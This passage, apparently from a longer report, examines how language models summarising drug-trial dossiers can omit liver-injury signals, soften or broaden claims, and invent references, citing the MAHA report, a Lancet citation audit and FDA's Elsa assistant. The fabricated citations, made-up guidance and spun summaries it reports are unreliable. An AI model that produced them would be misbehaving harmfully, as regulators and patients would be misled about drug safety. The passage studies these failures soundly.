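No single liver-related term reaches 1 percent of patients, but together the terms affect 3 percent of the drug group and 0.6 percent of the placebo group, a fivefold difference. A model that summarises the table row by row could correctly report that no term exceeded 1 percent without mentioning the combined difference. The FDA avoids this problem by asking applicants to count patients by their laboratory values, regardless of which term the coder chose.

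Pooling trials can also understate a risk that takes time to develop. Ximelagatran, a drug to prevent blood clots, caused no excess of high liver enzyme levels when patients took it briefly after joint surgery. In trials lasting more than 35 days, 7.6 percent of patients on ximelagatran had enzyme levels above three times the normal limit, compared with 1.1 percent on the older drug warfarin. A summary that combined all the trials would have reported a figure between the short-term and long-term rates. The FDA generally wants pooled figures for liver tests because rare cases are easier to find in large groups, but it also suggests a separate count of patients who took the drug long enough to be at risk, such as for at least a month.

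A wrong denominator has a similar effect within one trial. If 400 of the 1,000 patients had dropped out before anyone repeated their blood tests, the two cases would have come from 600 patients, and the predicted rate of severe injury would be 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 5,000. Counting events instead of patients distorts the result much more. If the drug group had 2,500 adverse events in all, a draft could correctly state that jaundice and hepatitis made up "less than 0.1 percent of reported events", but the reader would learn almost nothing about the risk to a patient.

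Finally, a summary can mention the cases but make them sound harmless. "Two patients developed high enzyme and bilirubin levels with no other identified cause" might become "isolated, reversible laboratory changes occurred". Every word is defensible, since there were only two cases, both patients recovered and the evidence came from blood tests. But recovery is weak reassurance, because almost all the ximelagatran patients with high enzyme levels also improved, whether or not they stopped the drug, yet at least one patient in the trials died of liver damage.

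Some of this softening begins with human authors, and models pass it on. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested how models handle "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. The models judged treatments more favourably when an abstract contained spin. When 22 models rewrote the abstracts in simpler language, they tended to keep the spin. An applicant that uses a model to condense a study report containing spin will therefore probably get a summary that contains it too.

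As a safeguard, FDA asks applicants to report any potential Hy's law case promptly, even before ruling out other causes, and to list possible cases in the marketing application with a narrative for each. The two patients should therefore appear in the dossier, but a reassuring summary gives the reviewer little reason to look for them, and their narratives may be too poor to establish what happened.

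### Why checking every sentence misses an omission

Suppose the draft on the invented trial says that event rates were 62 and 61 percent, that most events were mild, and that nobody had liver failure. The tables support all three statements, so a checker who compares each sentence with the source gives the draft a perfect score. The checker has no reason to open the laboratory listing, because no sentence in the draft refers to it.

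Two different measures are involved:

support = supported statements in the draft ÷ all statements in the draft

coverage = important facts in the draft ÷ all important facts in the source

Checking a summary sentence by sentence measures only whether the source supports each sentence. Cutting a draft can improve its score, since a shorter text contains fewer statements that could be wrong. Coverage, or how much of the important information the summary includes, is harder to measure. A simple count of facts isn't enough, because a summary that included nine of ten important facts would score 90 percent even if the missing one was the pair of Hy's law cases.

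In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a detector for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. They cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. The gap was smaller in another evaluation they cite, of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, which found omissions in 47 percent of summaries and hallucinations in 42 percent.

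Their detector learns from 5,000 hospital admissions which sentences in the notes doctors tended to carry over into their own summaries. For a new patient it ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a doctor would be to include it and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks which of these the AI-written summary covers, and the detector flags the rest:

possible omissions = 100 highest-ranked sentences − sentences the summary covers

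Lin and colleagues tried this on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two doctors independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary, and in 24 of the 25 summaries, both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. When a language model ranked the candidates instead, both doctors confirmed an omission in only 12 summaries, so an ordinary instruction to look for missing facts would have found fewer omissions.

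The exact number of omissions is less certain. Of the 250 candidates, at least one doctor accepted 141 but both accepted only 71, so doctors often disagree about what a summary should include. Lin and colleagues also did not mix in harmless sentences to see how often the doctors would wrongly call them omissions.

A similar detector for trial dossiers would face two further problems. It would learn from past summaries, including their habitual omissions. And the dossier may not describe a Hy's law case in any sentence. The enzyme level is in one row of a listing, the bilirubin in another and the negative hepatitis test in a third, and the danger is apparent only when someone puts them together.

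### What models do to qualified claims

The best evidence on softened and broadened wording comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three kinds of broadening:

- The original describes the people studied, and the summary describes a whole category of people or treatments.
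- The original uses the past tense ("reduced pain"), and the summary uses the present ("reduces pain").
- The original reports a result, and the summary recommends an action.

One diabetes trial concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", although the trial's conclusion had made no claim about safety.

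Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When given a simple request to summarize them, DeepSeek produced 46 summaries with a broad conclusion, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 and LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, although the newest Claude model tested produced 40 with a broad conclusion.

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies backfired, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion across the models. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that setting the models to generate text with less randomness reduced the odds by 76 percent, a change that companies drafting submissions can easily make.

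These counts overstate the number of dangerous summaries because they treat a change of tense as broadening even where the evidence justifies it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified each change. They tested the newer models in March 2025, and later ones may behave differently. But the kind of change made to the dulaglutide sentence matters in a dossier, where "no liver failure occurred among 1,000 patients over six months" can easily become "the drug is safe for the liver".

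### Narratives and trial summaries

In *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*, presented at a conference in November 2025, Cossio and Pazos tested Google's Gemini on the step before the summary, which is writing a narrative of each case. They gave it 30 published case reports, averaging 1,025 words, of adverse events that doctors had linked to semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic. Gemini took about ten seconds per case to fill in a narrative template based on the ICH guideline for study reports, with sections on the patient and study, medical history, the adverse event and test results.

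The narratives scored 7.5 out of 10 on average. Clarity of the treatment dates and study group scored lowest, at 6.4, and completeness of basic patient details scored 7. Published case reports usually describe patients in ordinary care, who have no study group, so the sources may account for part of the weakness. But the dates matter a lot, because a drug can't have caused a rise in a patient's enzyme levels that happened before the first dose.

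Such details matter more for diagnosing liver injury than for diagnosing most other harms. John Senior, a doctor at the FDA, wrote in 2014 that neither blood chemistry nor a biopsy is enough to diagnose drug-induced liver injury without clinical information. In the longer ximelagatran trials, 37 patients had both high liver enzymes and high bilirubin, and for at least 13 of them nobody could find another explanation. Separating those 13 from the rest required information that belongs in the narrative, including other illnesses, medicines, alcohol use and hepatitis test results. The woman with jaundice in the earlier invented case had taken paracetamol, so her narrative would need to include the dose and dates before anyone could decide whether she met Hy's law.

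Cossio and Pazos worked for Cytel, which provides statistical services to drug companies. They reported no scores for narratives written by people. Their test started with reports about a suspected harm from the drug, so it didn't measure whether the model could detect one.

Two early studies of summaries written by language models used older models, so neither is a good guide to what current models can do. Landman, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports*, tested GPT-3.5 at Pfizer on the safety tables that go into study reports. The same year, Australia's securities regulator found that its staff summarised public submissions better than Llama 2, a model from 2023.

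*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model summarized 200 completed trials separately for doctors, patients and insurers, with instructions to use only the supplied trial record. One person then scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored 2.73 for statistical claims and 2.71 for balanced reporting. Their main weakness was unsupported claims, where they scored 1.55.

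Williams also used an automatic checker to estimate whether each sentence followed from the trial record. Its results had almost no relation to the human scores for unsupported claims (a correlation of −0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Software that checks summaries sentence by sentence can therefore fail even at the task it is designed for. This was a limited test, though, because the checker was a small, older model and one person scored the 51 summaries.

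The trial records in this experiment covered the design and the main outcomes and had no separate fields for adverse events, so a model could hardly have omitted a safety signal. None of these experiments tested for such omissions directly, though a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could add two Hy's law cases to otherwise ordinary trial tables, have several models and several medical writers summarise the tables, and count how many summaries mention the cases. The nearest evidence from drug submissions is still the AutoIND study, where the toxicology drafts did worst on emphasis.

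### Human summaries lose signals too

People also omit and soften information, and a fair assessment of models has to allow for that. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (2026) cites more than fifteen years of research in which doctors' discharge reports were often incomplete. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models' summaries of clinical records were as good as those by medical experts in 45 percent of cases, better in 36 percent and worse in 19 percent.

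These averages may not hold for rare dangers. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients from the models' errors. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) did assess safety. Model-written notes scored nearly as well as doctors' notes for completeness (4.00 against 4.16 out of 5), but the gap was wider for patient safety (4.06 against 4.50).

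When FDA approved the diabetes drug troglitazone in January 1997, a reviewer could truthfully have summarized its trials as showing no liver failure among 2,510 treated patients. But 1.9 percent of these patients had liver enzyme levels above three times the upper limit of normal, compared with 0.3 percent on placebo, and two had jaundice along with levels more than 30 times the limit. Doctors later reported dozens of cases of liver failure, and the drug left the American market in March 2000.

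An applicant's human writers may also have a motive to soften safety findings, because their company wants approval. A language model has no such motive of its own, but it learns from texts by people who do, and the applicant writes its instructions. In 2025, good human writers were still better than models, at least at not broadening a source's conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles, while the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

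### Fixed checks around a model

Since models and people both miss things, one option is to give part of the checking to ordinary software that applies the same rules every time. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, describe such a system, called PROVE. The authors work at the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb. PROVE checks the tables, figures and listings from which writers draft a study report, in five steps:

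1. It reads the files, along with the trial protocol and the statistical plan.
2. A language model works out what each row and column means, for example that "subjects with any TEAE" and "patients reporting an adverse event" refer to the same thing. (A TEAE is an adverse event that begins or worsens after treatment starts.)
3. The software links each number to its meaning, its place in the file and related numbers elsewhere.
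4. Fixed programs test the numbers. They recalculate percentages, compare patient totals between tables and check that no subgroup is larger than the group that contains it.
5. PROVE reports each discrepancy with the value it found, the value or relationship it expected, the location and the rule.

The language model's only task is to recognise different wordings for the same thing, which fixed programs do badly. It never determines whether a number is right.

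Lu and colleagues generated data for ten versions of an invented lung cancer trial and planted 15 errors in each. When the tables used the labels the programs were written for, PROVE found every error, with or without a model. After the researchers reworded the labels, PROVE found 53 to 59 percent of the errors without a model, depending on the method of matching labels. With ChatGPT 5.2, it found 99.3 percent, missing one error and raising no false alarms.

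Seven biostatisticians each checked one of the packages without AI tools. On average they found 47 percent of the errors, and only about half of the problems they marked were real. They were asked to spend at least 15 minutes and encouraged to continue for up to 45 more, far less time than a company would spend on a real trial, where a second programmer often recreates the tables independently. Still, errors also get through in practice. Lu and colleagues cite five sets of published corrections to briefing documents for FDA's cancer drug advisers in 2023 and 2024, some by companies and some by FDA. Other experiments address the separate question of how well people catch errors in text that a model wrote.

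The 99.3 percent applies only to kinds of error that PROVE already had a rule for, because the researchers planted no others. PROVE also looks for numbers that contradict each other, but the invented liver trial has none. The summary is true, 620 out of 1,000 patients is 62 percent, and the two patients are in the listing.

PROVE lets companies add their own rules, and Hy's law would make a good one. FDA lists possible cases by three criteria: enzymes above three times the limit, bilirubin at least twice the limit, and alkaline phosphatase, which rises when bile ducts are blocked, below twice the limit. A short program could apply these to every patient's blood tests, whatever terms the coders had used. Another rule could require a narrative for each patient listed and a mention of the cases in the safety summary. A language model would then only have to judge whether a passage mentions them,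 which is much easier than deciding what matters in a dossier. These rules would have caught the two patients, but only because Zimmerman had already recognised the pattern. No rule would exist for a new kind of harm, so someone would still have to notice it in the listings and narratives.

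## Invented references: the MAHA report and the medical literature

A dossier also cites evidence from outside the applicant's own trials, mostly articles in medical journals. If a language model supplies the references, some of those articles may not exist. The best-documented official example is a US government report on children's health from May 2025. The report came from the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, a group of cabinet officials and government scientists led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes FDA.

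### Seven missing studies

The commission blamed chronic illness in American children on poor diet, chemicals, screen time and too much medicine, among other things. Its report had 73 pages and 522 footnotes. On 29 May, a week after publication, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto of the news outlet NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist.

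Anyone could have made the same checks. One footnote cited a study of teenagers' mental health in *JAMA Pediatrics*. The reporters wrote to the listed first author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had not written it. The journal issue in the footnote contained no such article, and the link to its DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give an article, did not work. A Google search for the exact title of another cited study, on asthma drugs, led only to the MAHA report. Harold Farber, the lung specialist listed as its first author, denied writing it.

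NOTUS gave details of four of the seven invented references. In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) followed what happened to the claims that cited them.

| Claim in the first version | Invented source | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 percent of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20 percent depressive symptoms | An article with Keyes as first author | A real survey report with figures of 21 and 17 percent |
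| Drug advertising to the public leads parents to ask for antidepressants inappropriately | Two articles, from 2008 and 2009, on advertising and children's prescriptions | A vaguer claim, with a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
| 25–40 percent of mild asthma cases are "overprescribed" | An article with Farber as first author | "There is evidence of overprescription", with a real study by Farber |

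Tuquero counts only these four as nonexistent and says the other three are real articles that the commission misrepresented. NOTUS has kept its count at seven.

The commission also misused studies that do exist. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo. It also cited a study of college students for a claim about screens and children's sleep, and named the wrong journal.

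### Signs of a language model

The Washington Post found more direct evidence of how the commission compiled its references, in a story that also ran in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. Some web addresses in the footnotes contained the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have reported finding in its output. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, at least 21 links were dead, and a news article on school recess was credited to a different wrong author in each of two footnotes.

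The string is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to collect sources. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the missing studies, because at least one of the footnotes containing the string led to a real article, about baby formula. Careless people also produce dead links and duplicates, but they seldom cite a nonexistent article with a plausible title, a suitable journal, an issue number and a real expert as its author, as language models often do. A model is therefore by far the most likely origin of the missing studies, although the government has not confirmed it. When reporters asked whether the commission had used AI, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred them to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero.

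### Corrections that needed correcting

Leavitt called the problems "formatting issues", and the health department said that it had corrected minor errors and that the substance remained the same. Officials replaced all seven references within a day. According to Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025), two of the replacements were real studies by the authors named in the invented ones, and five were entirely different sources. NOTUS counted at least 18 changed citations in all. The White House did not mark the new changes, and it deleted notes about earlier ones.

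Several of the corrected references still did not support the text. The commission cited an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers to show that therapy works better than medication for children, but Cuijpers told NOTUS that it covered only adults. A corrected footnote on the decline of school recess cited a real study, but it compared the classroom behaviour of children with and without recess. Farber's real asthma study covered one public insurance programme in Texas, and Farber had warned against applying its results to the whole country.

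The officials apparently looked for sources to fit sentences they had already written. In a drug dossier this would be a serious fault even if every source existed, because a safety claim should follow from the evidence. But an invented reference doesn't make a claim false. Keyes told USA Today, in a story carried by the Press Enterprise, that her earlier results were "generally in the ballpark" of the commission's figures.

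Another official report, by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government, shows that invented references can enter during final formatting. The report, delivered in July 2025, examined a computer system for enforcing welfare rules. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an academic alerted a journalist to references to two books and an article that did not exist. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article, a critique of welfare conditions that the report cited to justify principles of software design. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its staff had given a language model the full source list and the draft citations and asked it to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output but missed some errors. The report also contained an invented quotation from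 a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. The employment department demanded the return of the final payment, about 98,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review procedures, but stood by its findings.

### The Lancet audit

Invented references have also reached the medical journals that applicants and regulators rely on. On 7 May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. It covered the Open Access subset of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that the sample contained 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references. Each paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research, has a unique identifier. The team checked the 97.1 million references that included one and excluded the other 23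 percent.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

1. Software looked up the paper to which the identifier belonged and compared its details with those in the reference.
2. If they differed, a series of filters, some of them using AI, removed harmless differences such as abbreviated titles.
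3. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. If no database had the title, they classed the reference as fabricated. If one did, they classed it as an error, meaning a real paper with the wrong identifier.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
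|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (22 per 10,000) | 51.3 in the last quarter |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

The share of papers containing fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The twelvefold rise in many headlines is the increase in the number of fabricated references, which grew faster because the average per affected paper rose from about 1.1 to 1.6. Most affected papers had only one or two, but 18 of the 30 references in a paper on rerouting urine after bladder surgery were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

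Fabricated references this rare are hard to count, because a checker that wrongly flagged even one real reference in 1,000 would produce far more false alarms than true finds. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is a second look at the reference lists of 50 surveys of AI research. The first version reported that 17 percent of the references were fabricated, but correcting the method for extracting and classifying them reduced the figure to about 0.14 percent. The Lancet team tested their system on 500 records and put its precision at 91 percent, meaning that about nine in ten references it classed as fabricated really were. At that rate, around 360 of the 4,046 would be false alarms, far too few to explain the increase.

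The audit probably missed many more than that. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it had another paper's identifier. Invented references without an identifier were in the excluded 23 percent. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team also didn't estimate how many fabricated references their system missed.

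A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), suggests a much higher number, with an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone across PubMed Central and three archives of preprints and working papers. It measured how much the share of untraceable titles had risen since before language models came into use. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the second audit's rate for PubMed Central as 0.27 percent, about 20 times the Lancet audit's rate even in late 2025. The true figure could well lie between the two, since the Lancet method misses references without identifiers and a rise in untraceable titles can have other causes.

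Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They had acted on about 45. Some of the others were only weeks old, but most were older. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former journal editors favour retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference, while Topaz would correct those where the reference is incidental.

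### What the audit cannot show about cause

The audit shows that a cited title can't be found, but not how the reference got into the paper. Topaz and colleagues list three possible sources: language models, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts). Changes in what the archive includes may also have contributed to the rise.

The main evidence that language models caused the rise in invented references is its timing. The rate stayed flat throughout 2023 and rose sharply from mid-2024. The team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days between a paper's submission and its publication. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so publication delay alone would put the start of the rise in the first half of 2023. Authors would also have had to adopt the tools gradually, which is plausible, but the audit didn't measure adoption. The second audit provides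 more direct evidence, because it found that invented references were especially common in manuscripts whose language showed signs of AI assistance.

Experiments show that models can produce such references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The models invented a reference in 55 percent of responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 percent, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21 percent of its references.

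Fifty of the passages contained a fabricated reference when published. The models rarely reproduced that reference and usually invented a different one. This fits the idea that models make up a new reference each time, but also means that nobody can trace a published fabrication to a particular model by prompting the model again.

### How an invented reference could reach a dossier

Invented references pose the greatest risk in applications that rely on published literature. In the European Union, a company can use published studies in place of its own animal tests and clinical trials if the active substance has been in established medical use there for at least ten years. The American "505(b)(2)" route lets applicants rely partly on studies by others. The references in such an application take the place of trial data. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence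 may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented citation in a journal paper may amount to misconduct when citations function as data.

Companies also search the literature for safety reports after a drug goes on sale, at least once a week in Europe. A model that summarises the results could invent a case report or a reassuring study. The risk should be lower than in the 26-model experiment, because a literature search returns real records with identifiers. But Deloitte's staff also gave their model a list of sources and still got references to nonexistent books.

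Invented references may be easiest to miss in background sections, because reviewers have less reason to read those sections closely. In the hypothetical case of the woman with jaundice, the applicant might want to explain why paracetamol was the more likely cause. A model could write "Jaundice has occurred at ordinary doses of paracetamol in patients of this age" and add a convincing but invented citation to a liver journal. This would make the investigator's opinion look better supported than it was, and could help get a possible safety signal classified as an unrelated event.

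The shared dossier format offers some protection against invented references. Under the ICH guideline on the clinical parts, applicants should include copies of all references in the Clinical Overview, which they can't do for an article that doesn't exist. For the Clinical Summary and the study reports, they should include copies of only the important references and provide the rest on request.

A company that doesn't use a model could still unknowingly rely on fabricated evidence by citing a real review that cites nonexistent studies. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. In the Lancet audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types.

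### Three checks on a reference

Checking a citation means asking whether the source exists, whether it says what the text claims, and whether it is the right evidence for the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research tool called CiteTracer that separates the first two questions, but a safety claim depends on all three.

Software can do most of the checking that a source exists by looking up the DOI or PubMed identifier, retrieving the record and comparing the title, authors, journal and year. Checking only that the identifier works isn't enough. In the 26-model experiment, one model gave the exact title of a real heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Even when models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the author list wrong almost half the time, typically by keeping the first author and inventing the others.

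Current tools for checking references still raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, of which 33 were faulty. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At that rate, it would flag about 250 real references in a dossier with 500 references, two of them invented. If each took two minutes to look up, the work would take a little over a working day, which is not much for a drug application. Some of the errors came from extracting references from PDF files, so a company that keeps its references in a database should see fewer. But dossiers also cite unpublished company reports that no public database contains, so the company needs its own index to check those.

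Software can only partly check whether a source says what the text claims. If the writer or the model has to supply the exact supporting sentence, a program can confirm that the sentence appears in the article. A language model can also search a long article for relevant passages. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, since a sentence about adults may seem to support a claim about "patients". People make mistakes with references too, and earlier research that the Lancet team cites found some kind of error in about one in four references in medical journal articles.

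Judging whether a source is the right evidence takes someone who knows the field. Cuijpers's overview exists, and an accurate summary of it could have passed any sentence-by-sentence check, but it was the wrong evidence for claims about children. An expert also has to look for missing studies, because checking the listed references can't reveal them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

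### What confidentiality hides

None of these audits and news stories concerns a drug application. That is only weak evidence that applications are free of invented references, because outsiders can rarely check them. NOTUS was able to check the MAHA report's references using only the published report, a search engine and a few emails to the supposed authors. FDA normally doesn't disclose that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists. After approving a drug, it publishes its own staff's reviews but doesn't routinely release the full dossier.

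A reviewer who found an invented reference would probably ask the applicant about it. The applicant is legally responsible for what it submits, but it could replace the reference without anyone outside the company and FDA finding out. Other invented references may get past the reviewer. A busy reviewer might ask FDA's assistant Elsa about an unfamiliar study instead of looking it up, and FDA employees have said that Elsa has invented studies.

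Researchers could learn more from European dossiers, because EMA publishes clinical overviews, summaries and study reports for many new medicines once it has finished evaluating them. They could extract the references, run them through the Lancet team's procedure and check the flagged ones by hand, comparing dossiers from before and after 2023. The study would miss confidential American INDs, but it would give the first measured rate of invented references in documents that regulators use.

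## The FDA's Elsa, from June 2025 to December 2026

Elsa is a language-model assistant that FDA employees use to summarise, compare and search documents, including the dossiers that companies submit. According to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*, the name stands for Efficient Language System for Analysis. Within a year of its launch, most of the agency was using generative AI. In that time the FDA replaced Elsa's model, moved the assistant to another company's cloud and connected it to far more data, but published no test of its accuracy. Most of what the public knows about its errors comes from a few employees who spoke anonymously to reporters.

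### Pilot and launch

In May 2025 the FDA announced that a group of its scientific reviewers had completed a pilot of generative AI. Marty Makary, the new commissioner, said he was "blown away" by its success. He told all of the agency's centres, which handle drugs, vaccines, devices and other products, to start deploying such tools at once and finish by 30 June, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA plans to roll out AI agency-wide for reviews in June* (2025).

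Elsa opened to all FDA employees on 2 June 2025, four weeks ahead of schedule. According to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), the consultancy Deloitte built it from an earlier system called CDER-GPT. CDER is the FDA centre that reviews drugs. Elsa's language model was Anthropic's Claude.

In its launch announcement, FDA listed several tasks for Elsa. They differ greatly in how easily a person can check the result.

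| Announced task | How to check the output |
|---|---|
| Comparing drug labels | Read the two labels side by side |
| Writing code for databases | Run the code on data with a known answer |
| Speeding up reviews of trial protocols | Compare the output with the protocol |
| Choosing sites to inspect | Also inspect some sites that Elsa ranked low |
| Summarising adverse events | Go back to the listings and patient narratives |

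Summaries of adverse events take the most work to check, and a mistake in one could most directly hide a danger to patients.

Makary's evidence that Elsa saved time was an anecdote from one reviewer, who told him that "what took him two to three days, now takes six minutes" (Al-Faruque, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*, 2025). Assuming eight-hour working days, that would be a saving of more than 99 percent. But Makary didn't identify the task or say whether the six minutes included checking the result. Novo Nordisk's 10-minute study reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Employees who spoke to the health news site STAT were less impressed and called the launch "rushed".

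### What Elsa could read in 2025

At first, Elsa had no internet connection and could draw only on the files employees gave it and what Claude had learned in training, which ended in April 2024.

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes early trials by employees. Two senior officials asked Elsa who ran the agency. It named Robert Califf, who had been commissioner in April 2024 but had since left, and listed Stacy Amin as chief counsel, though she had left in 2021. Old training data explains the first mistake but doesn't fully explain the second, because Amin had left more than two years before the training data ended.

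A reviewer had better results after uploading test reports to Elsa, asking questions about them and having it compare them with technical standards. The reviewer checked the answers and reported only two minor mistakes, which they blamed on the age of the training data. The error rate is unknown without the number of answers checked.

FDA described Elsa at launch as a secure way for employees to "access internal documents". But a reviewer said in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* that Elsa had no access to agency files, partly because FDA didn't want Anthropic's engineers to see them. CNN (2025) also reported that Elsa could not reach many of the documents reviewers needed. These accounts are compatible if employees had to give Elsa the internal documents themselves. Jeremy Walsh, then FDA's chief AI officer, more or less confirmed this in May 2026, when he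 said staff had previously had to "bring data to Elsa".

Elsa started in Amazon Web Services' GovCloud, a service for sensitive government data, and moved to Google's cloud between December 2025 and May 2026. FDA's launch announcement and its next major announcement, in December 2025, both name GovCloud. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool*, published on launch day, also cites FDA as saying that Elsa was built there. Google's cloud appears only in FDA's May 2026 announcement. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, places the original version in Google's cloud, probably by assuming that the later arrangement had applied from the beginning.

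### Invented studies and invented guidance

On 23 July 2025 CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees, which Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* summarizes. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three reported that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said. Employees had also tested it with simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children, and received confident wrong answers.

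The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One made-up document was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of law and got one that didn't work. Invented guidance could lead a company to delay a trial or run an unnecessary study to satisfy a rule that doesn't exist.

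Elsa almost certainly made such errors, since several employees independently described them to two news organisations and language models are well known to make them. The accounts don't show how often this happened, because none of the employees gave a count and people are more likely to remember and report an invented study than unremarkable answers.

Officials disputed CNN's story but conceded its main point, that Elsa can hallucinate. An FDA spokesman told Gizmodo that the information was "mischaracterized and taken out of context" and that the sources were disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate and got no answer. Makary told CNN that he had "not heard those specific concerns" and that using Elsa was voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*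 (2025). Walsh acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, "could potentially hallucinate", according to The Decoder, though Gizmodo attributes the remark to Makary. The health department went further, telling NOTUS that such models "inherently hallucinate" and that FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training for this reason.

### Walsh's claim that Elsa "can't hallucinate"

A month before CNN's story, Walsh had told an industry conference that Elsa was designed to give citations when working on documents. "It can't hallucinate, it's not allowed to," he said (RAPS, 2025). He later narrowed the claim, saying that Elsa couldn't hallucinate if an employee used it with a document library and it had to cite the documents, but that without a library it could hallucinate like any other model.

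The narrower claim fits most of the employees' stories. The invented studies and guidance probably came from ordinary chats in which Elsa relied on its training, although this isn't clear from the news reports. Requiring a model to cite supplied documents should prevent most invented references, because software can check whether the cited document is in the library.

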